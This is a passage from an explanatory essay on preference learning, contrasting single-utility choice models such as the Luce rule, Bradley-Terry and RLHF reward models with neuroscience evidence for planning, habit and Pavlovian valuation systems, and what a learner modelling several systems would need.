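# Learning human preferences without assuming a single utility function

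## What do standard preference-learning methods assume about people?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person prefers from their choices, ratings or behaviour. Engineers use it to rank search results, recommend films, teach robots and train chatbots to give answers that people like. Most of the methods assume that a person has a single set of values, mostly acts on it and sometimes makes random mistakes. Neuroscientists and behavioural economists often describe people as having several brain processes that each put their own value on the options and jointly produce the choice. Deciding whether preference learners could or should use this more complicated model first requires understanding what the simple one assumes.

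Suppose a canteen wants its ordering app to predict what one customer, Lena, would like for lunch. When offered soup or curry, Lena chose soup 30 times out of 40. When offered curry or salad, she chose curry 20 times out of 30. She has never been offered a choice between soup and salad. A standard preference-learning method uses these records to give each dish a score, then uses the scores to predict how often she would choose soup over salad.

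Economists call such a set of scores a utility function. It assigns each outcome A a number u(A), so that u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if the person prefers A to B or is indifferent between them (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006, *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*). Such numbers exist only if the person's preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The idea that a person's choices are enough to reveal these numbers also comes from economics. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize AI researchers for often taking this idea for granted.

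For a task with many steps, such as driving home through traffic, the counterpart of a utility function is a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the driving, given an assumption about how people turn reward into action. A reward model does a similar job when chatbots are trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a neural network to give the preferred answer the higher score, then tune the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning at a high level, though the two differ so much in practice that people often treat them as separate fields.

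### The Luce rule

All of these learners need a choice model, an assumed link between what a person values and what the person is seen to do. The model can't assume that people always choose the option they value most, because people contradict themselves. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment in which the economist John Hey gave 53 people the same hundred choices between gambles in five separate sessions and paid them according to the results. Between the first and second sessions, participants changed 11 per cent of their choices on average, and everyone changed at least one.

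The usual answer is a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each option i has a positive weight, and the person picks each option in proportion to its weight:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

where S is the set of options on offer. Lena's records fit the weights 6 for soup, 2 for curry and 1 for salad, since 6/(6 + 2) is 75 per cent and 2/(2 + 1) is two thirds. The probability that she would take soup over salad is then 6/(6 + 1), or about 86 per cent. With all three dishes on the menu she would take soup 6 times out of 9.

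For pairs, statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. The Boltzmann form writes each weight as an exponential, $w_i = e^{\beta u_i}$, so that the probability for a pair becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (u_i - u_j)}}$$

Here β is a rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person takes the better option more reliably. With β = 1, Lena's utilities are 1.79, 0.69 and 0 (the natural logarithms of her weights), and the formula gives the same 86 per cent. Only differences between utilities affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every utility changes nothing. Doubling every utility while halving β also changes nothing. This is why, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, one cannot estimate β without some known reward function to calibrate it.

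Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, still call Bradley-Terry the predominant approach. Part of the appeal of the Boltzmann form, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), is that researchers can treat many kinds of feedback as Boltzmann choices and so let a robot learn from all of them together.

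### The assumptions inside the rule

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard interpretation of the randomness in the rule. At any given moment, a person's liking for each option is a fixed utility plus a random term, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the random terms are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Luce rule with exponential weights. Gaussian terms instead give an older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Both models consist of one utility function plus independent noise.

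If a person has a single utility function, one number for each option determines all their judgments about it. Somebody who chooses gamble A over gamble B should therefore also put a higher price on A. But experimenters have repeatedly found people who choose A and then price B higher, and Rieskamp and colleagues report that there is no real consensus on whether to believe the choice or the price.

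Independent noise means that a momentary rise in one option's appeal doesn't affect the appeal of the others. This assumption fails when two options are similar. The economist Gerard Debreu gave the classic example in 1960. A music lover choosing between a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and one of a Debussy quartet picks the Beethoven, say, 55 per cent of the time. A shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth under a different conductor. The music lover still picks the quartet when in the mood for Debussy, and otherwise picks one of the two Beethovens. So Debussy keeps its 45 per cent, the two Beethovens share the rest, and Debussy is now the most likely choice. The Luce rule can't produce this result because it fixes the odds between any two options regardless of what else is on offer, a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. It would give each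 Beethoven 35 per cent and Debussy 29.

Reward models can rank answers wrongly when several of the answers are similar. Xu and colleagues trained one on queries that each had one answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three from its GPT-4. Even if a large majority of annotators prefer GPT-4's answers, the learned reward function scores GPT-3.5's higher. For example, if 70 per cent of annotators prefer the GPT-4 style and split evenly among its three similar answers, each of those gets about 23 per cent of the choices, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30 per cent. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced when annotators compare only two answers at a time, which is the common practice.

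The math is the same in both cases, but the annotators disagree with one another, while the music lover is one person in two moods. Economists often repair the Luce rule with a "mixed logit" model, in which the importance of price, comfort and so on varies from person to person but stays the same within each person. In the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects, the variation occurs within one person, who shifts attention from one attribute to another and discards the options that lack it. Both models reproduce the Beethoven pattern.

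Neither accounts for the decoy effect. In an illustration by Rieskamp and colleagues, a buyer is choosing between laptop A, which weighs 6 pounds and has a 15-inch display, and laptop B, which weighs 3 pounds and has a 13-inch display. The shop then adds laptop D, which has the same display as B but weighs 3.5 pounds. Although D is worse than B overall, adding it makes people more likely to choose B. No model of the kind described above can produce this, whatever the shape of its noise, as long as the utilities of A and B do not depend on the menu. Whenever B ranks first among the three laptops, it also ranks first among the original two, so adding D cannot make B more likely to be chosen. Experimenters have found the effect in choices among gambles, consumer products, job applicants and political candidates, both when comparing the same people's choices and when comparing different groups.

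Violations of transitivity are weaker evidence against the standard picture than they first appear. Tversky offered people gambles that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 in four small steps. Some people often chose the larger payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles, presumably because they hardly noticed a difference of 1/24 in the odds. When comparing the first and last gambles, they noticed the difference and chose the better odds, so their preferences formed a cycle. But Tversky had selected these participants for their inconsistency, and Rieskamp and colleagues conclude from the later literature that reliable cycles occur only in fairly unusual circumstances.

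The Luce rule makes a much stronger prediction than the absence of cycles, though, and that prediction often fails. In one experiment in their review, people preferred a first gamble to a second 59 per cent of the time, and the second to a third 72 per cent of the time. Under the rule the odds multiply, so people should have preferred the first to the third about 79 per cent of the time, but they did so only 51 per cent of the time. The second and third gambles had similar odds of winning, which seems to have led people to give more weight to the difference in their payoffs.

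The Luce rule also has no term for past choices, so the same two options always have the same probabilities, whatever the person did yesterday. Suppose Lena keeps ordering the canteen's soup out of habit for weeks after the recipe changes, even though she likes the new soup less than the curry. A learner that uses this rule counts each order as evidence that she values the soup. Annotators' preferences can also shift as they label many examples in a row, as Lambert notes, but training treats the labels as independent.

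### Why random error cannot stand in for a pull

Unlike slips, habits and temptation push choices in a consistent direction. For example, Lena can order dessert in the morning or pick it up at the counter at noon. Over 50 mornings she orders fruit 40 times and cake 10 times. Over 50 noons, with the cake in front of her, she takes fruit 15 times and cake 35 times. A Bradley-Terry model with one score for fruit and one for cake, fitted to all 100 choices, gives fruit a 55 per cent chance of being chosen, a utility lead of about 0.2. It predicts this same rate for both times of day, although she chooses fruit 80 per cent of the time in the morning and 30 per cent at noon.

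Adding noise to the model does not explain Lena's choices at noon. Suppose that fruit has the higher utility for her and that she is less careful at noon, so her β drops. She would still take fruit at least half the time, even at β = 0, but she takes it only 30 per cent of the time. Another common device, which Paul Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, assumes that labellers follow the rule in 90 per cent of cases and otherwise choose at random. This lowers a 75 per cent probability to 72.5 per cent, but it can never move a probability from above half to below half. The model can fit Lena's noon choices only by giving cake the higher utility.

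More data does not help either, because it makes the learner more confident in a wrong conclusion. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit, training recovers the version of the model closest to the real choice probabilities, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. Lena's supposed utility therefore depends on when someone recorded her choices. In a sample of 90 mornings and 10 noons, she chooses fruit 75 per cent of the time. With 10 mornings and 90 noons, the figure falls to 35 per cent, and the learner concludes that she prefers cake.

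*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, however, reports evidence from simulations and a user study that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β can approximate many known systematic biases, and that fitting β improves the inferred rewards. The approximation presumably works when a bias makes people less reliable without making them consistently wrong. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) starts from the remaining cases and states that Boltzmann rationality fails to capture systematically suboptimal behaviour.

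A better defence of the standard approach is to let the scores depend on the setting. Reward models already work similarly, since they score an answer given a prompt. With one pair of scores for mornings and another for noons, the model fits Lena's choices perfectly, which may be enough for pure prediction. But the two pairs rank fruit and cake in opposite orders, and the scores don't show whether her taste changes between breakfast and lunch or whether it stays the same and the sight of the cake overrides it. An app meant to serve her should act differently in the two cases.

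### Where the question came from

Treating inconsistency as error was an advance over standard algorithms, which assumed that some utility function accounts for everything a decision maker did. Real records rarely fit this assumption, and the algorithms could then return a trivial answer, such as a function that gives every outcome the same number and so makes any behaviour optimal. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, instead interpreted inconsistent behaviour as random deviations from a true underlying utility function. They worked with influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision problem with its uncertainties and payoffs. One of their two algorithms learns from a batch of records. The other adapts as records arrive, and suits people whose preferences change over time. In their tests the algorithms approached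 the true utility function after very few observations, but this result depends on the disputed assumption that such a function exists.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research organisation, highlighted this work in a 2012 post, "A brief tutorial on preferences in AI". He wanted methods that could learn a person's utility function from inconsistent behaviour. As far as he knew, nobody in AI had tried to base such a method on the findings of neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. On his reading of those findings, at least three valuation systems produce human choices (roughly, planning, habit, and reflex-like approach and avoidance), and only one of them resembles the true utility function that Nielsen and Jensen's algorithms search for. One possible approach is to learn only the planning system's values, but this makes sense only if the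 brain does have these separate valuation systems.

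## Does the brain value things with more than one system?

Neuroscientists usually describe planning, habit, and reflex-like approach and avoidance as three different computations. They borrow the descriptions from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from rewards which actions to take.

The model-based system plans. For each action, it predicts what could happen next, how likely each outcome is and how good that outcome would be now. The value of taking action a in situation s is

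$$Q_{MB}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s') + \max_{a'} Q_{MB}(s',a')\right]$$

where T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, R is the reward there, and the last term is the value of the best action available after that. Suppose Lena would rate the canteen's old soup 8 out of 10, its curry 5 and its new soup 3. As soon as a colleague tells her what the new soup tastes like, planning gives soup a value of 3, and she can switch to curry the same day. The drawback is the amount of work, which grows quickly with the number of steps to look ahead.

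The model-free system stores one number for each action and adjusts it after each experience:

$$Q_{MF}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{MF}(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = r + Q_{MF}(s',a') - Q_{MF}(s,a)$$

Here r is the reward, and δ, the reward prediction error, is what the action turned out to bring, including the stored value of whatever the person does next, minus the action's own stored value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the stored value. Nothing follows a bowl of soup, so δ is just r minus the stored value. With α = 0.1, Lena's first bowl of the new soup lowers soup's stored value from 8 to 7.5, and the second lowers it to 7.05. She has to eat nine bowls before it falls below curry's 5. Both systems are estimating how much she will enjoy the soup, and they disagree here only because the stored value is out of date.

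The Pavlovian system attaches value to a cue, such as the sight of a cake or the sound of a growling dog. A promising cue triggers approach and a threatening one triggers withdrawal, whether or not the response helps.

The usual way to combine planned and stored values is a weighted sum:

$$Q(s,a) = w\,Q_{MB}(s,a) + (1-w)\,Q_{MF}(s,a)$$

The arbitration weight w runs from 0 (only stored values) to 1 (only planning). The Boltzmann form of the Luce rule then turns the totals into choice probabilities. Just after the recipe changes, with w = 0.4 and β = 1, Lena's total is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6 for soup and 5 for curry, so she orders soup 73 per cent of the time. If she relied only on planning, she would order it 12 per cent of the time.

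Modellers can add the Pavlovian influence as a bias, πV(s), on whichever action approaches the cue. V(s) is the value of the cue, positive or negative, and π sets the strength of the bias. In the earlier dessert example, Lena took cake on 20 per cent of mornings, when she ordered ahead, and on 70 per cent of noons, when the cake was in front of her. With β = 1, a bias of about 2.2 towards the visible cake produces the whole shift without any change in her other values. Experimenters look for this bias by varying separately what people have to do and what they stand to gain or lose. In some trials people must press a button to win money or avoid a loss, and in others they must keep still. A positive π makes it easier to press for a win and to keep still to avoid a loss than the reverse, and people do tend to learn those two combinations more easily.

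A preference learner would have to invert the whole formula to infer values from choices. That is worth attempting only if its terms correspond to something real.

### Spoiling the reward

The classic test for telling habit from planning is outcome devaluation. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version in which an animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a second flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the levers. When the animal gets the levers back, pressing them no longer delivers pellets, so it can't learn anything new about them. An animal that plans will avoid the lever that used to produce the devalued flavour. An animal that relies on stored values will press both equally, because nothing has lowered either lever's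 stored value. The second lever controls for a general loss of interest in pressing.

Animals adjust to the spoiled flavour early in training but, under some conditions, stop doing so after a lot of practice. The two kinds of behaviour also depend on different sets of brain regions. This is strong evidence for two partly separate systems, but it comes mostly from animals.

The test has worked much less well in people, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) recount in *The evaluation of devaluation*. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, participants pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days kept going, as habit theory predicts. Three later teams ran similar experiments and found no difference between short and long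 training. Two of them noticed that most participants in both groups kept pressing, and concluded that one day had been enough to create a habit.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, because they knew they wouldn't have to eat it on the spot and might have been happy to keep it for later. So the team ran the experiment with money instead. Students pressed keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, both worth the same, and then learned that one of the two would now cost them money. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three.

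Both groups cut back sharply on the item that now cost them money, and the amount of training made no significant difference. The team had predicted a single cluster of goal-directed participants but found two, one of 71 people who adjusted strongly and one of 36 who adjusted less, though most of the 36 still adjusted somewhat. The 36 had rated the costly item better than the other participants had, which suggests that some of them had missed or misunderstood the announcement. In this study and in the data of two of the earlier teams, the people for whom devaluation had worked least well tended to look most habitual. The correlations were modest (0.32, 0.20 and 0.28) and the team had not planned these analyses in advance, so weak devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits.

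This doesn't mean that people lack habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which the same participants respond habitually when they have to answer very fast but follow their goals when they have longer to prepare. But the result is a reason for caution when inferring habits from a record of choices. If Lena keeps ordering soup after the recipe changes, she may be doing it out of habit, or she may not mind the new recipe.

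### The two-step task

Devaluation is also a one-off event, which makes it hard to measure how much each system contributes. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task designed to repeat the test on every trial. Seventeen healthy adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial, a participant first chose between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and B had the reverse odds. Each screen offered two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These four chances drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so participants had to keep learning.

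Model-free learning and planning can lead to different choices after a rare transition. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the blue screen and wins. Model-free learning raises the stored value of A because choosing A led to a win. For this to happen by the very next trial, the update rule must also use a fraction λ of the second-stage prediction error to adjust the value of the first choice. Planning favors B, because the win raises the value of the blue screen and B is more likely to lead there. If the best symbol on each screen had a value of 0.5 and the win raises the blue one to 0.6, then under planning A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.57.

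| Last trial | Effect on repeating the first choice: model-free | Effect on repeating the first choice: model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | More likely | More likely |
| Rare transition, win | More likely | Less likely |
| Common transition, no win | Less likely | Less likely |
| Rare transition, no win | Less likely | More likely |

A purely model-free learner responds only to whether the last trial paid, while a planner responds to the combination of payment and transition. On average, the participants did both. They were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, and the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The effect of winning was clear in 14 of the 17 people and its dependence on the transition in 10, with 7 showing both. Participants also generally tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had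 paid.

When Daw and colleagues fitted the weighted sum to each person's choices, the median w was 0.39, with the middle half of participants between 0.29 and 0.59. The mixed model fitted better overall than either planning or model-free learning alone. They also estimated that the mixture best describes 48 per cent of the wider population and model-free learning alone best describes 18 per cent, though 17 participants is a small sample for such an estimate.

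The scans showed a mixture of model-free and planned value in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, rather than a separate system for each. This region has long been the best candidate for the site of model-free learning because its activity follows reward prediction errors. Daw and colleagues had expected its activity not to depend on the structure of the task, even in people whose choices did. The planned part of the signal was larger in people whose choices showed more planning. One explanation Daw and colleagues offer is that planning helps to train habits. The brain may use errors in planned predictions to adjust stored tendencies, which would then produce the choices that planning favored without further planning. Brain scans of this type measure blood oxygen, not the firing of particular cells, so the two signals could still have different sources within the region.

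### What else could produce the pattern

After the two-step task became the standard tool for measuring the two systems, researchers found other strategies that produce the same choices.

Akam and colleagues simulated several of them, first checking whether planning wins more rewards. In the original task, a planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. They then built a simpler version with larger differences between good and bad options, which animal researchers need because animals won't plan without a benefit. In that version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

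However, the new version made the model-free learner appear to respond to the combination of payment and transition, which is supposed to be the mark of planning. This happens because, when the learner picks the better symbol, common transitions usually end in a win and rare ones usually don't. It also tends to have a strong preference on those trials, so it repeats the choice whatever the outcome. An extra term in the statistical analysis corrects for this. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) likewise showed that small changes to the design can make purely model-free learners look like planners.

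Some strategies still look like planning after the correction. A learner can treat the last trial as a cue and pick up a rule such as "after a win on the blue screen, choose B". Ordinary reinforcement can teach this rule, and following it doesn't require predicting where B leads. Akam and colleagues think this is mostly a danger with heavily trained animals, which have thousands of chances to learn such rules. They accept the strong evidence that people plan when they know the task's structure in advance.

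The opposite error is also possible, because planners can look as if they rely on stored values. Feher da Silva and Hare discovered this by accident, as they describe in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. Their participants responded to rewards in a way that neither kind of learning could explain, and the researchers concluded that people had misunderstood the task. To clear up the confusion, they rewrote the instructions as a story in which one thing physically causes another. The change also removed all the evidence of model-free learning. The full paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), uses simulations to show that a pure planner with a wrong picture of the task can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner. For example, someone who believes that choosing A improves the odds on whichever screen comes up would repeat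 A after any win, which is sensible planning given that belief.

This is a serious challenge to the figure of 0.39, which may partly measure confusion. It is weaker evidence that people have no model-free system. A story makes planning easier, so people may have planned more with it even if they relied partly on habit without it. Understanding the task doesn't guarantee planning either. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) report evidence of this in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*.

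Dezfouli and Balleine raise a separate objection, arguing that people plan with whole sequences of actions. Someone tying a shoelace chooses to tie it and then goes through the steps without deciding on each one. In the two-step task, a person might choose "left, then left" as a unit, win, and repeat it without attending to which screen came up in between. This looks like model-free learning, but the person never stored a value for the separate steps.

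In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) tested this idea. In the original task, every win ends on the same picture of money, so a person acting automatically can lose track of how they got there. Morris and Cushman replaced wins and losses with scores from −5 to 5 and showed clearly which final option had produced each score. In simulations of this version, planning with action sequences no longer produced choices that looked like model-free learning. The 96 people in the analysis still repeated first choices that had led to higher scores, whatever the transition. They also showed signs of using action sequences, such as pressing the second button faster when repeating a pair of moves that had just been rewarded.

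Morris and Cushman's experiment also bears on that dispute, though it was not a reply to Feher da Silva and Hare. Participants read a cover story about spaceships, had the transitions explained to them and did 25 practice trials, but they still showed the model-free effect. Some of these online participants may still have misunderstood the task, since the main safeguard was to exclude the five who had rushed through the instructions in under a minute. On balance, past rewards seem to influence people's choices directly, though probably less than the early estimates implied.

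### Does choice need values at all?

The weighted sum adds a planned value to a stored value, which makes sense only if both are on the same scale. Neuroeconomists call such a scale a common currency, and the brain could use it to compare an apple with an hour of free time. Some evidence suggests the brain has one. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions the idea, describes scans in which the same regions at the front of the brain respond to money, pleasant smells, tastes and attractive faces. Activity in one of these regions varies with the rate at which a person trades money for the chance to see attractive faces.

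Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain doesn't normally choose by calculating values, though they accept that it can when it has to. Many choices need no such calculation. Somebody looking for a flat can compare rents, pick the cheapest if the difference is large enough, and otherwise compare sizes. Simple rules like this reproduce many well-known patterns in how people choose between gambles.

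Hayden and Niv also doubt that researchers have found value signals in the brain. In an early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, the region behind the eyes most often associated with value, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. They propose a stricter test. If cells encode value, two symbols that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce the same response as one symbol that promises 0.2. They knew of no experiment that had tried this. Interventions haven't settled the matter either. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, stimulating the region can bias choices, but experiments that damage it or switch it off have had conflicting results.

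Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain often learns tendencies to act instead of storing values. One such method, actor-critic learning, strengthens an action when its outcome is better than expected and weakens it when the outcome is worse. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner may end up always taking the third, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but its strengths don't show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first. A preference learner that treated these strengths as values would conclude that the fourth action is worthless.

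An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people have the same problem. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. They then chose between the worse option in the winning pair and the better option in the losing pair. They tended to pick the one from the losing pair, though it was plainly worse. This is hard to explain if they had learned how much each option was worth, but it makes sense if they had learned which option to choose within each pair.

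Sripada (2026) defends the other side in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. He argues that learning a tendency still requires a common currency, because the learner has to know how good each result was to adjust the tendency. The currency may be absent when the person later chooses. He concedes that a person using a simple rule doesn't add up the value of the options, but experiments suggest that people pick their rules according to how well each has worked in the past and how much effort it takes.

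The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Sripada has shown that rewards need a common scale somewhere in the process. But Hayden and Niv's argument that the brain may not compute values at the moment of choice largely holds, and that is the moment a preference learner observes. If a choice comes from a learned tendency, it shows which option did better in the past, but not by how much or compared with what.

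Different ways of measuring value also give different answers. Some people, for example, choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Hayden and Niv side with the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who concluded that people construct their preferences when asked for them. The neuroscientist David Redish and colleagues suggest instead that each way of measuring value draws on a different decision system. If Redish and colleagues are right, a learner could use the disagreement to tell the systems apart, but if Lichtenstein and Slovic are right, there may be no stable value to find.

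Sripada also considers systems whose outputs can't be added together. Suppose planning gives option A 12 units and option B 4, while a learned tendency favours B without giving it a number. He proposes that the brain compares the systems instead of the options, and follows the one with the better record after accounting for speed and effort. Morris and Cushman treat the weighted sum as compatible with both blending two values on every trial and switching between systems from trial to trial. But blending and switching predict different choices. Blending made Lena order soup 73 per cent of the time. With the same numbers, she would order it 62 per cent of the time if she followed her plan on 40 per cent of days and her habit on the rest.

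### How many systems?

Even if several influences are at work, the number three is mostly a convention. Other candidates include action sequences and the tendency to repeat the last choice, which Daw and colleagues had to include in their model. There are also halfway cases. A person might store predictions about which situations an action leads to, and combine them with up-to-date rewards when choosing. This person would respond at once if the soup got worse but not if the canteen moved it to another counter, so the behaviour is neither full planning nor the model-free kind of habit.

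The brain's apparent division into systems may come from a single principle. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial agent made of two neural networks. The first learned to earn as much reward as possible while staying close to the behaviour of the second, which learned to imitate the first in the simplest form it could. The second network became a habit system, although the researchers hadn't designed it to be one. The agent learned to navigate to two destinations, one of which came up more often in training. When the researchers removed the first network, the agent always went to the more common destination, whatever the instructions. Some patients with frontal brain damage make similar mistakes. The same design reproduced typical results from research on self-control, reward learning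 and judgment, including behaviour that psychologists describe in terms of a fast System 1 and a slow System 2.

This agent has two ways of acting but only one set of rewards. Its default network makes it more likely to go to the familiar destination but doesn't raise that destination's value. Lena's soup habit is similar in the weighted sum, because its stored value is an old estimate of the same enjoyment that planning predicts. So evidence for several systems doesn't by itself show that one person has several sets of preferences.

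The arbitration weight also varies with the situation. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) confirmed in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* that planning does not increase reward in the original two-step task across a wide range of simulated learners. They then designed a version in which planning does increase reward, and participants planned more without being told to. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) reported in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment guide which strategy people use. A weight estimated in a laboratory game may therefore poorly predict how the same person shops or chooses videos.

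A modeller can reasonably assume that past rewards, predicted outcomes and visible cues each affect what people choose, in proportions that vary by person and situation. It would be a mistake to assume exactly three modules, a separate set of wants for each, or one fixed weight per person. It is safer to treat each term in the formula as a possible influence to test against data, and to check directly what people believe and want before attributing a puzzling choice to habit.

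## What would a learner need in order to model several valuation systems?

A preference learner runs its choice model backwards, from what a person did to the values that would have made those choices likely. Bayes' rule expresses this as

$$P(\text{values}, w \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid \text{values}, w, \text{history}, \text{beliefs}) \times P(\text{values}, w)$$

The last factor is what the learner assumes before it sees any choices, and the factor before it is the model of the person. If the person has a single utility function, the Luce rule supplies that model. If planning and habit both influence the person's choices, the learner can instead use the weighted sum of planned and stored values, but then it must know or estimate much more about the person.

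*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists and machine-learning researchers developed this kind of inference separately. Both groups usually assume that people choose so as to maximize their long-run reward. They need an assumption of this sort because many combinations of a reward function and a way of planning produce the same behaviour, as Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*.

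### Two levers

Suppose Lena plays a game in which lever A has long given her a prize worth 10 to her, and lever B a prize worth 4. The experimenter then makes A's prize worthless, tells her so, and hides all further prizes so that her stored values can't change. A's value under planning is now 0, but its stored value is still 10. B's value is 4 in both systems. If planning has a weight of 0.3, A's combined value is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, and B's is 4. With β = 0.5, she chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5 × 3)), or about 82 per cent of the time.

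A one-utility learner that is given β infers from the 82 per cent that A is better than B by 3. An app that relied on this learner would keep giving Lena a prize she knows is worthless.

A two-system learner treats the lead of 3 as a mixture, made up of w times A's planned lead and 1 − w times its stored lead. If it knows that w is 0.3 and that A's stored lead is 10 − 4 = 6, it can solve for the planned lead:

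$$\frac{3 - 0.7 \times 6}{0.3} = -4$$

This is correct because Lena now values B's prize 4 more than A's. But if the learner wrongly assumes a weight of 0.5, it infers a planned lead of 0 and concludes that she is indifferent. If it assumes a weight of 0.7, it infers a lead of 1.7 and prefers A again. All three versions predict that she will choose A 82 per cent of the time, so recording more presses of the same two levers would not expose the mistake.

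Errors about her history can mislead the learner in a similar way. If the learner has the right weight but thinks that A's old prize was worth 8, it infers that she slightly prefers A. Even with the right weight and history, the estimate is less precise because the learner has to divide by 0.3. After 100 presses, the standard error is about 0.5 for the one-utility estimate of 3 and about 1.7 for the two-system estimate of −4. The extra model is therefore useful only if the learner can measure or infer the weight and the history, and even then it needs more data.

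### What the model has to specify

Besides β, the learner has to specify what each system values, how the systems combine, what the person has experienced, believes and currently wants, and which of the resulting numbers counts as the preference.

Both of Lena's systems estimate the worth of the same prizes, and Kim and colleagues make a similar assumption about planning. Their method infers one reward function shared by several planners, which look different numbers of steps ahead, and learns how much each planner contributes in each situation. They fitted it to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On episodes not used for fitting, it predicted 65 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 per cent of the drivers', while a standard method with unlimited foresight predicted 55 and 63 per cent. These results suggest that a learner can fit both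 a shared set of values and a changing way of using them, though better prediction doesn't prove that the inferred rewards are right.

Habits may also involve no stored values. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, modelled a habit as a count of repetitions. The strength of the habit of pressing a key was the share of times the person had pressed it after the same two preceding presses. If someone pressed it on 30 of 40 such occasions, the strength was 0.75, whether or not the presses had been rewarded. A learner can therefore model this kind of habit from the sequence of actions alone, whereas to model stored values it also needs to know what rewards the actions earned.

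The learner also needs a rule for what shifts the arbitration weight, because the weight varies with the situation. Participants in *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* planned more on trials with higher stakes, and less when the links between choices and outcomes kept changing. Planning can be too slow when time is short, and Kool and colleagues point out that if mental effort counts against planning, relying on habit may be rational whenever planning would add little reward. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* explicitly models such a trade-off.

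Fatigue seems to matter too, though the evidence is harder to quantify. The review *Understanding Lifestyle Dissonance* reports that sleep deprivation promotes habitual responses, and that stress does so mainly in people whose levels of the hormone cortisol rise in response. A commentary by Boddez, Buabang and colleagues (2018) describes how Chen and colleagues tested the effect of sleep by depriving some participants of it. So a learner would need to know that Lena had slept badly and how much bad sleep affects her.

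Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, wrote out a complete rule. In their system the weight on planning is

$$w = \rho\,(1 - F)$$

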